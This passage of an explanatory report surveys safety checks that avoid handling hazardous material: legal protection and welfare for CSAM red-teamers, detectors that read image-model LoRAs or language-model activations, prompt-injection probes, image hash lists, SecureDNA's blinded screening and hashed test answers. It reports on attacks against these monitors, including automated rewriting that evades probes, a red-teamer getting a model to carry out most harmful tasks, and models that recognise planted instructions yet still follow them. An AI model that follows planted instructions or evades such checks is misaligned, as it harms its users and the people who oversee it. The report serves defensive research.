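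OpenAI also asks states to make clear that deliberately trying to generate CSAM is a crime, even if a safeguard blocks the request. This would help prosecutors, but red-teamers send the same kind of requests as offenders, so without a safe harbour their tests could be crimes even when the model refused. States that criminalise attempts therefore have more reason to adopt a safe harbour.

State law may already give testers some protection. Mithani reports that Arkansas's possession law has an exception for adversarial testing, but Mai and colleagues list no state exemptions. Even if a state has an exception, it cannot protect a tester from federal prosecution. Senator Cornyn's bill, which the Senate referred to a committee in July 2025, would give limited protection from liability to companies that follow official advice on screening their training data (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill concerns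 known CSAM in training data, so a company would still need separate protection to test a finished model's outputs.

### The people who look at the images

Testers who have a legal defence can still be harmed by what they see. Kale and colleagues cite research linking exposure to CSAM with trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, and note that this makes it harder to use safety methods that need a lot of human work. Mai and colleagues list the effects on researchers' welfare among the reasons so few people study the subject. These effects are better documented in content moderators, the subject of Lewitzka and colleagues' study of altered images, than in model testers.

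Blurring images or removing their colour might help testers less than it helps moderators. A moderator often needs only to recognise that an image is abusive, but a tester may have to judge how old a person looks or whether the image meets a legal definition, and those judgements can depend on details that blurring removes. Testers also have to keep trying until a safeguard fails, so they may see the worst images when they succeed.

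Proxies protect testers as well as keeping them within the law. The raters in Creţu and colleagues' study looked at images of children wearing glasses. With real CSAM, they would have had to examine abusive images and estimate each child's age. Software could do some of this work, but OpenAI recommends that people review what automated systems flag before a company reports it, because a mistaken report can waste investigators' time and harm an innocent person.

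Authorisation would probably concentrate this exposure. If a year of testing produced 20,000 images for review, 200 people at different companies would see 100 each, while ten authorised reviewers would see 2,000 each. Fewer people would be at risk, but nobody has shown that the total harm would be smaller, since the two-thousandth image may harm a reviewer more or less than the first. A specialist body could at least select and train its reviewers, limit their hours and provide counselling. British ministers could make such measures a condition of authorisation under section 111.

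The illegal images and the models that can produce them would also be held in fewer places. This would make them easier to guard, but a theft or a dishonest employee could do more damage. The authorised body may also use storage outside its own control. Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) reports that Congress has passed a bill allowing cloud companies to store CSAM evidence for the police, with protection from most lawsuits. According to the article, an "approved vendor" needs only a contract and a letter of notification, with no government certification. The bill covers evidence, not model testing, but a testing body that stored its results with an outside company would face the same question of who had checked that company.

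An authorised tester could reduce all of these risks by deleting images promptly where the law allows, or by using methods that assess a model without generating images.

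## Reading a model's internals instead of its content or outputs

A check can look for signs of dangerous training in a model's weights or activations without having the model produce anything. For image generators, the most developed methods examine LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are small add-on files that specialise a larger model, for example in one painter's style. LoRAs take little computing power to make and are easy to share, and offenders have made some that target particular children.

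Websites such as CivitAI host LoRAs for anyone to download, and CivitAI reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of new ones in a month. Its staff could not inspect pictures from each one, and US law forbids them to try generating CSAM as a test. The uploaders' descriptions aren't reliable either. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting site and found detailed training records in only about a fifth of them.

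### Random noise instead of a prompt

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, describe a method called Gaussian probing, which they developed at MIT, Boston University and Thorn. It works on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Normally a prompt steers the process, but Gaussian probing uses none:

1. The software attaches the LoRA to the image model.
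2. It feeds in random noise drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve.
3. The model processes the noise for 30 steps while the software records the activations in selected layers. The software never turns the result into a picture.
4. The software repeats this with other samples of noise and averages the recorded activations.
5. A simple classifier uses the averages to label the LoRA as ordinary, adult or CSAM.

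For each layer, the average is:

*F* = (1 ÷ *mT*) × the sum of *h*(*j*, *t*) for *j* = 1 to *m* and *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *h*(*j*, *t*) is the list of activations at step *t* for noise sample *j*, *m* is the number of samples and *T* is the number of steps. With 512 samples and 30 steps, *F* is the average of 15,360 lists. The software uses the same noise for every LoRA, so differences in *F* come mainly from the LoRAs.

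In MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, one of the researchers says that they "never run the model all the way to the end". They also decided against searching for the inputs that best expose a harmful LoRA, because the search might find inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might treat it as an attempt to generate CSAM.

### Results on real CSAM LoRAs

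Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on LoRAs for three image models. The ordinary and adult LoRAs came from CivitAI, and authorised bodies provided access to the CSAM ones.

| Image model | CSAM LoRAs | CSAM LoRAs detected | Ordinary LoRAs flagged as CSAM | Adult LoRAs flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | All | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
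| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 4.21% | 1.90% |

Some of the adult LoRAs may have been flagged correctly, because their makers could have included CSAM in the training images. The team recommends inspecting these LoRAs further.

Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that their results show only that the groups are separable in this data, not that detection would be near-perfect in real use. With so few harmful LoRAs, the true detection rates for the three models could be as low as about 85%, 92% and 96% despite the perfect scores. Even those figures assume that the LoRAs are independent examples, so the evidence is weaker if one person made several of them. The team withheld the LoRAs' origins to avoid helping anyone find them.

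The false alarm rates matter a great deal on a large platform. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 uploaded LoRAs specialise in CSAM. At a false alarm rate of 1%, about one flag in 11 would be correct, and at the FLUX rate, about one in 43. An American platform could not lawfully check the doubtful cases by generating images, so it would need other evidence or help from an authorised body.

A classifier might also learn how people train harmful LoRAs instead of what the LoRAs do. To check for this, the team compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that reads a compressed version of the raw weights. The team scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both methods scored about 0.92 on adult and ordinary LoRAs from CivitAI. When the team removed a clue that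 came only from people's training habits, the raw-weight classifier's score fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94.

The method covers only LoRAs trained directly on the harmful material. It doesn't address harmful abilities that arise from combining several LoRAs, and the team has not shown that it works on complete image models.

Nobody has to look at an abusive image to run the finished check, but building it required labelled CSAM LoRAs. Authorised bodies kept these files, and the researchers never possessed them. Security and computing limits at those bodies restricted the researchers to four noise samples for each FLUX LoRA, compared with 512 for the other two models. Each image model also needed its own classifier, so when a new model becomes popular, an authorised body may have to find and hold harmful LoRAs for it before anyone can build a tested detector.

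### Reading the weights alone

Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built a detector in July 2026 without using any harmful LoRAs. It also never runs the image model. A LoRA changes a layer by adding a matrix, Δ*W*, to the layer's weights. In the simplest case, its effect on an input *x* is:

Δ*W* *x* = *γ* × (*a* · *x*) × *w*

The product *a* · *x* measures how strongly a cue, such as a word in the prompt, is present in the input. The vector *w* is what the LoRA adds to the layer's output when the cue is present, and *γ* sets the strength. The detector extracts only *w* because it carries the subject the LoRA has learned to draw. Real LoRAs are more complicated, so the detector calculates the strongest output direction of each matrix, known as its leading left singular vector. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it joins the directions from 16 matrices into a list of 12,480 numbers,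 which an ordinary classifier can take as input.

The team used the age of the people pictured as a proxy. They trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and another 657 on subjects such as birds, scenes and textures. They ran Gaussian probing on the same LoRAs for comparison. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| What the classifier had to identify | Weights alone | Gaussian probing |
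|---|---|---|
| Age group of the people pictured | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus of the animals pictured | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Which of seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the last score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. Reading the weights also takes much less computing power, because it requires only some linear algebra and no graphics processor.

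To check for false positives, Africa and colleagues ran their age detector on 627 LoRAs for unrelated subjects, and it gave no confident answer for any of them. They also trained 270 LoRAs on mixtures of adult and child faces. The detector's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, but passed the halfway point only when they made up about 55% of the images. With the threshold at the halfway score, the detector could miss a LoRA trained mostly on adults and partly on children.

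Drawing children is legal in most contexts, so a platform could not remove a LoRA just for drawing them. The platform would also need a second detector for sexual content, and nobody has shown that the two together would recognise CSAM. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that success on their proxies doesn't guarantee success on the real material. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

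Neither study ran a fairly obvious experiment, in which an authorised body that already holds CSAM LoRAs could run the weight-based detector on them and publish only the scores. If the detector worked, developers could use harmless LoRAs to build versions for new image models, and the authorised body would need its illegal collection only for testing.

### Probes on a language model

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text or images. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

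*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations after a given token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and a high *z* indicates harm. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so calculating *z* takes almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a medium-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a small separate language model would take about 8 billion.

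That paper describes the successor to Anthropic's first filter. Its probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifier behind it is based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe passes on a suspicious conversation, the system combines the two scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The first stage can also have many false alarms, since it only sends conversations on for a closer look. Over a month, the probe sent on about 5.5% of real traffic. Anthropic puts the additional computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original filter.

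As in the first filter's training, each label covers a whole text, so a harmless opening may carry a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight in the probe's training loss:

Weight of token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ ÷ *τ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ₛ ÷ *τ*) over all tokens *s*

The number *τ* controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. A token with a low score gets little weight, so the probe can give an innocent opening low scores without much penalty. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight and a large penalty. The team also averages *z* over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

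The paper compares four versions of the filter.

| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

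The saving in computation is very large, but the size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% in its 2025 paper, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that the table gives for the previous generation. The two-stage system without a probe refused even fewer queries. The evidence on security is weaker than it appears, because the last vulnerability rate is based on a single success in 198,000 attempts. Chance alone could produce that result even if the true rate were as high as the previous generation's.

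### Short requests in long documents

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe can fail badly on inputs that differ from its training data. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary code. Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones barely affect the average.

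Kramár and colleagues scored short stretches of text and used the highest score. Their chosen probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using Flash for everything, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

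Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal representations than over its output. Google's results, reported by Kramár and colleagues, give this argument only limited support. When an automated attacker rewrote harmful requests, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text itself, missed 21%. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

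### A million labelled passages

In November 2026 the company Reflection AI described a more elaborate probe for its own model, Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The probe has only about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score also reflects what came before. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in conversations with an agent, while flagging 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text, detected 72.7% of the harmful passages.

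Many of the harmless conversations in that test were deliberately difficult. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. It did less well on single requests with no surrounding conversation, where language models reading the text detected more at low false alarm rates. The team also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With flagged attacks counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

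Building this probe involved far more hazardous material than running it does. The training set contained 1,041,072 labelled passages, of which 233,735 were harmful. Some came from real use and outside suppliers, and an automated red-teamer generated many of the others. That red-teamer got Beam to carry out 84 of 100 harmful tasks within 256 attempts per task. The company therefore has to guard an effective attack tool as well as the examples it produced.

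Detection kept improving as Alfano and colleagues added examples, which gives developers a reason to collect more. But Cunningham and colleagues found no benefit from training their simpler probe on more than about a quarter of their data. If a simple probe is accurate enough, developers may be able to keep a smaller stock of harmful text.

A language model labelled all of Reflection AI's passages, using several rounds of questions for each. With the probe, a language model therefore reads the training conversations beforehand instead of reading every conversation during use. Hostile text could still mislead the labelling model, but that would add some wrong labels to a large training set instead of immediately causing a wrong verdict.

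### The presence of an injection and its success

Researchers have also proposed several ways to detect prompt injection from a model's internals. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examined whether five of these methods detect that a planted instruction is present or that the model is following it. Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and ran 2,000 attacks on each model. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially followed the planted instruction, and 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

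The table gives each method's AUROC for distinguishing attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | What it reads | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Attack-related words that the activations suggest | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
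| Attention Tracker | How far attention moves away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | How closely planted text resembles trusted instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Activations just before the response | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that an obvious injection produces a strong internal sign of an attack but is also easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may produce a weaker sign but influence the response more. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring that influence, because a model has to draw on the planted text to follow it.

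Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from acting on it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of 634 cases in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still failed to act defensively.

An overall detection rate can therefore mislead an operator. PIShield had the best overall score on Gemma, 0.935, but did worst on successful attacks against Qwen. A company could use this type of detector to log every attempt, but to stop a hijacked agent it needs a signal that tracks whether attacks succeed. Gupta and Tembey's version of J-lens uses activations from the response, so it cannot block an attack before the model begins to answer.

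The study tested only two fairly small models and one prompt format. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, and they acknowledge that differences in wording or length could explain part of the pattern. The pattern is more credible because its direction was the same on both models for all five methods, but the exact scores may not hold for other systems.

### The model still reads the content

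An attacker can plant an instruction in the text for a guard model to answer "safe", but a simple probe can't follow instructions because it only does arithmetic on activations. It also has no tools. Using a probe doesn't expose another model to the hostile text, because the activations come from a model that was going to process the text anyway. An attacker can still look for text that produces a low score.

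The monitored model still takes in the content, and it may have tools. A probe on an e-mail assistant can raise an alarm when the assistant starts to follow a stranger's instruction, but other software has to stop the assistant before it sends anything. In Anthropic's system, the second classifier also reads the text of conversations that the probe passes on.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A business that rents a model through another company's service usually lacks that access, and a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave the probe out. Activations also differ between models, so a developer will generally need to train a new probe for each one. This requires running harmful examples through the new model, which gives the developer a reason to keep those examples for as long as it releases new models.

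## Matching against a list that stays secret

Classifiers and probes have to work on new material, so their makers have to train them on harmful examples. A check that only looks for known items, such as photographs the police have already found, can be much simpler. Somebody authorised to see the originals computes a hash of each one, and everyone else compares hashes.

### Codes for known images

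The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, keeps a list of this kind. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, an assessor looks at each image, and if it is criminal, software creates a hash and adds it to the list. The IWF shares the list with companies and the police. When a user uploads a picture, a platform can compute its hash and check whether it is on the list.

The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to the list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, 14 assessors classify images, while 17 analysts search for material and respond to reports. If the assessors shared the additions equally, each classified about 22,650 criminal images and videos that year, besides any that turned out to be legal. Without the list, moderators might have to look at the same image every time somebody uploaded it, so the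 list probably prevents far more exposure than it causes. The remaining exposure, however, falls on very few people.

A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated code, so a resized picture no longer matches. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, and the software counts the positions at which two codes differ. Real codes are much longer, but suppose the list contains the code 10110010 and the software accepts up to two differences. A resized copy with the code 10110110 differs in one position and matches, while an unrelated picture with the code 01001110 differs in six and doesn't. Accepting more differences catches more altered copies but flags more unrelated pictures.

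Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* explains that perceptual hashing compares how images look, not what they depict. Two very similar images may therefore match even if they show different things. Very different images of the same thing won't match, so a second photograph of the same abuse from another angle would probably go undetected.

Neither kind of hash can recognise new material, because somebody has to identify an image before its code can go on a list. Image generators make this a growing problem, since they can produce a different picture for every request. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that staff assessed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The IWF adds such images to the list just as it adds photographs. Hash matching works best against images that people share repeatedly. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) also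 recommends that certain services use it against intimate images shared without consent.

### Why DNA needs more than a hash

Biologists often order DNA from suppliers that build it from a sequence of four chemical letters, and some laboratories make their own with benchtop machines. Someone could use either to obtain part of a dangerous virus, so many suppliers compare each order with a list of hazards. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), the developers of a free screening system called SecureDNA estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily monitor 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. The members' screening software typically ignores stretches shorter than 200 base pairs (letters of the sequence), and experts must review doubtful matches.

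Both the order and the list may be secret. An order can reveal what a drug company is working on, and the list can reveal which new threats worry the experts and which variants of a known threat the system detects.

Ordinary hashes would protect neither secret, because short DNA sequences are too easy to guess. There are 4³⁰, or about 1.15 billion billion, possible sequences of 30 letters. A thousand programs, each hashing a billion sequences a second, could try them all in about two weeks. An attacker who started with the genomes of known viruses would need much less time.

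Adding a secret key to the hash would stop outsiders from guessing. But the supplier and the database would both need the key to produce matching codes, so each could still guess the other's sequences. SecureDNA instead gives the key to a separate keyserver, which applies it to sequences it cannot read. Cryptographers call this an oblivious function.

### How the blinding works

The supplier's software cuts an order into short overlapping stretches, called windows, and treats each window *s* as follows:

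1. It turns the window into a number, *M*(*s*), with an ordinary hash function.
2. It chooses a random exponent *β* and sends *M*(*s*)^*β* to the keyserver. This step hides, or blinds, the window.
3. The keyserver raises the number it receives to the power of its secret key *k* and returns the result.
4. The supplier's software removes the blinding with a second exponent that cancels *β*, which leaves *M*(*s*)^*k*.
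5. It sends this keyed hash to the database, which holds a table of hazards that went through the same process, and the database reports whether there is a match.

A small example can use arithmetic modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. Let the window's number be 2, the blinding exponent 4 and the key 3. The supplier sends 2⁴ = 16. The keyserver computes 16³ = 4,096 and returns the remainder, 2. The supplier raises this to the power 3 to undo the blinding and gets 8. That equals 2³, the window's number raised to the power of the key, so a hazard with the same number would appear in the database's table as 8.

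The last exponent cancels the blinding because 4 × 3 = 12, which is one more than 11, and all the numbers in this example give 1 when raised to the power 11. The last exponent equals the key only by coincidence. With a blinding exponent of 5, the supplier would send 9, receive 16 and raise that to the power 9, which also gives 8.

The keyserver cannot tell which window the supplier is checking. It received 16 in the first example, but a window with the number 3 and a blinding exponent of 6 would also have produced 16. With numbers this small, the supplier could easily work out the key from the reply. The real system uses numbers so large that cryptographers believe this is infeasible, though nobody has proved it.

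Anyone who stole the key could go back to guessing sequences, so SecureDNA divides it among several keyservers. With five servers and a threshold of three, for example, any three can process a window together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. The toy key can be split among three servers as the shares 8, 2 and 7, any two of which are enough. If the first two servers take part, each raises 16 to a power based on its share, and they return 6 and 8. The supplier multiplies these to get 48, which leaves a remainder of 2, the same value the single keyserver returned. The servers also renew their shares regularly, so an attacker would have to break into enough servers to reach the threshold between renewals.

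| Party | What it receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order and the verdict | Whether the order matches a listed hazard |
| Keyservers | Blinded numbers | How many windows the supplier is checking |
| Database | Keyed hashes | The order's length, which entries match, and possibly whether different orders share sequences |
| Curator | The hazards | The entries that the curator adds |

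The supplier still sees the order because it has to make the DNA. With a benchtop machine, the order does not have to leave the customer's laboratory in readable form.

### A trial on real orders

SecureDNA compares DNA windows of 30 or 42 base pairs, and protein sequences of 20 amino acids, so it can screen orders as short as 30 base pairs. Even a window that short is unlikely to match by chance. If the list had a billion entries and a supplier checked 67 million random windows of 30 base pairs, the chance of even one match would be about 6%. Unwanted matches come mainly from sequences that dangerous and harmless organisms share, so the developers compare the list with public genetic databases and remove those sequences.

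The list also includes mutated versions of some hazards. To learn which windows they could defend against mutations, the developers needed to experiment on a real virus, and they chose M13, which infects only bacteria. SecureDNA describes tests of about 21,000 variants at each of nine places in the virus. The developers then looked for windows with similar features in dangerous organisms.

Baum and colleagues tried the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million base pairs, that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. About six million of these base pairs stored digital data and had no biological purpose, and none triggered an alarm. The system would have refused 0.41% of the sequences, or roughly 600. The developers investigated these and found that every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so they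 counted no random false alarms.

Customers might count some of the refusals as mistakes. About 38% concerned relatives of the listed viruses, and some of the customers were probably doing legitimate research. For such cases, a laboratory's biosafety officer can sign an exemption for particular hazards. The researcher attaches it to the order and confirms their identity with a security key or a one-time code. The trial was also a weak test of how many hazards the system would miss, because ordinary orders contain few of them. The developers tested detection separately on sequences from controlled organisms.

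### Limits on guessing

A supplier must be able to check whether a sequence is on the list, so a dishonest supplier could try to reconstruct the list by checking many sequences. The servers therefore limit how many windows each supplier can check in a day. At a million a day, trying every sequence of 30 letters would take about three billion years, although an adversary would start with the most likely ones.

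These limits depend on the servers identifying who is asking. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the system authenticated suppliers too weakly, so an attacker could in some circumstances get around the limits. The fault was in how the programs established connections, and they did not break the cryptography. They considered the risk low, partly because SecureDNA also monitors traffic for unusual behaviour. A later version of the software fixed the fault with a method they had proposed.

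SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, since public documents already describe most known hazards. The team thought secrecy mattered mainly for the few newly discovered hazards and for the choice of mutated versions, which the system changes periodically. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy important, and point out that a much simpler design would be possible without it. Each supplier could download a public list and check orders on its own computers, which would also keep the orders private.

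The 2024 paper supports the team's view of the known hazards. All the entries at that time came from public hazards, and the system showed users which hazard their order had matched. Secrecy may become more valuable if scientists add threats that are not yet public, as Baum and colleagues hope.

### Research that reviewers have to read

A list of known sequences, like a list of known images, may miss something new. Baum and colleagues expect AI tools that design proteins to gradually make SecureDNA less effective. They suggest that online design services keep records of hazardous designs so that curators can add them to the list.

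Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025) found that suppliers' screening software could not reliably detect some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and developed patches that greatly improved detection. Many of the redesigned proteins might not work in practice. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, 2025) ran laboratory tests on harmless proteins and concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape screening while keeping its function.

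Wittmann and colleagues then had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists needed the data and software to check the study, but an attacker could use them too. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some of them wanted everything published so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more. The team delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the patches, and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which controls access as follows:

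1. A researcher applies to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. IBBIS keeps the material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software.
4. An approved researcher signs an agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, before receiving any.

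The rules let IBBIS declassify material if the risk declines, and let another trusted organisation take over if IBBIS closes. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and sharing the material indefinitely, which is sensible because the data could remain dangerous long after a normal research grant runs out.

The arrangement still relies on secrecy among the people with access, although Microsoft says it provides "responsible access" instead of relying on secrecy. SecureDNA can return a yes or no without revealing its list, but a scientist who wants to reproduce a study needs the actual data and software. Each approval gives another recipient a copy, and IBBIS then depends on that recipient to obey the agreement and store the file safely.

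### Test questions with hashed answers

Hashes can also hide the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test doesn't mean publishing a guide to the subject. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing readable questions with hashed answers. A developer would hash the answers that a model gave and count how many matched. Creating the test takes four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers and sends both to an auditor.
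2. The auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and return their own hashes.
3. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The auditor can therefore remove doubtful questions without seeing any answers. But hashes match only when the text is identical, so an answer that differs by one character counts as wrong. Bricman recommends questions with a single unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. A test limited to such questions would leave out much of what makes a model useful to an attacker, including its ability to explain a procedure or find a mistake in one.

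Anybody who can list the possible answers can hash each one until one matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two attempts. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor at his suggested settings. He also mixes each question into the hash of its answer, so an attacker has to start again for every question. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all would take one core about a week, but 100 cores would finish in less than two hours.

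A language model can shorten the search by putting the most likely answers first. If the correct answer is among a model's first 100 guesses, one core will find it within 100 minutes. Bricman argues that such a model already had some of the knowledge. But a person with 100 possible answers doesn't know which is correct until one matches the hash. A published test will also become easier to break as models improve, and nobody can withdraw downloaded copies.

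SecureDNA's keyservers suggest a possible remedy, which is to have a server process each answer with a secret key. The server could limit the number of guesses, and the organisers could switch it off if the test became too easy to break. But developers could no longer run the test entirely on their own computers, and the organisers would have to decide who could use the server.

Hashing the answers also leaves the questions readable. It would not have made the 122 questions withheld from WMDP safe to publish, because a question can be sensitive without its answer. The answers would also have been easy to recover, since a question with four options takes at most four attempts.

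### The people who know what is on the list

Someone has to know what the hazard is before a computer can hash it. For images, that person is the IWF's assessor, and for a hashed test, it is the expert who wrote the question. Baum and colleagues say SecureDNA is designed so that no one knows its complete list. Scientists could each add hazards without revealing them to the keyservers, the database or one another, but each would still know their own entries. At the time of the paper, SecureDNA's staff watched for reports of new threats and added the sequences themselves. For a threat that was not yet public, Baum and colleagues suggest that only the researcher who reported it and one approved curator might need to know about it.

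Such a small group would make leaks less likely but mistakes harder to find. If the curator added a harmless sequence, suppliers could refuse legitimate orders, and neither they nor the database operator could read the entry to find the mistake. If the curator left out part of a dangerous virus, the omission might go unnoticed until someone ordered it.

The US government has made a public agency the curator of its list. Its new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the single letters of a DNA strand). According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying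 them. NIST will also test screening systems and suppliers, so its staff will probably need hazardous sequences, or proxies for them, for the tests as well as for the list.

The policy also requires screening systems to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. SecureDNA's database can detect that an order matches an entry, but it doesn't have the order itself. If investigators needed the full sequence, the supplier would have to provide it, so the customer's privacy would depend on the order not being flagged.

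SecureDNA could reduce curators' mistakes by borrowing the agreement step from Bricman's test. A sequence always produces the same keyed hash while the key is unchanged, so the database could accept an entry only after two curators had independently submitted it. This could catch some errors without showing the list to anyone else, but a second person would have to know about each new hazard.
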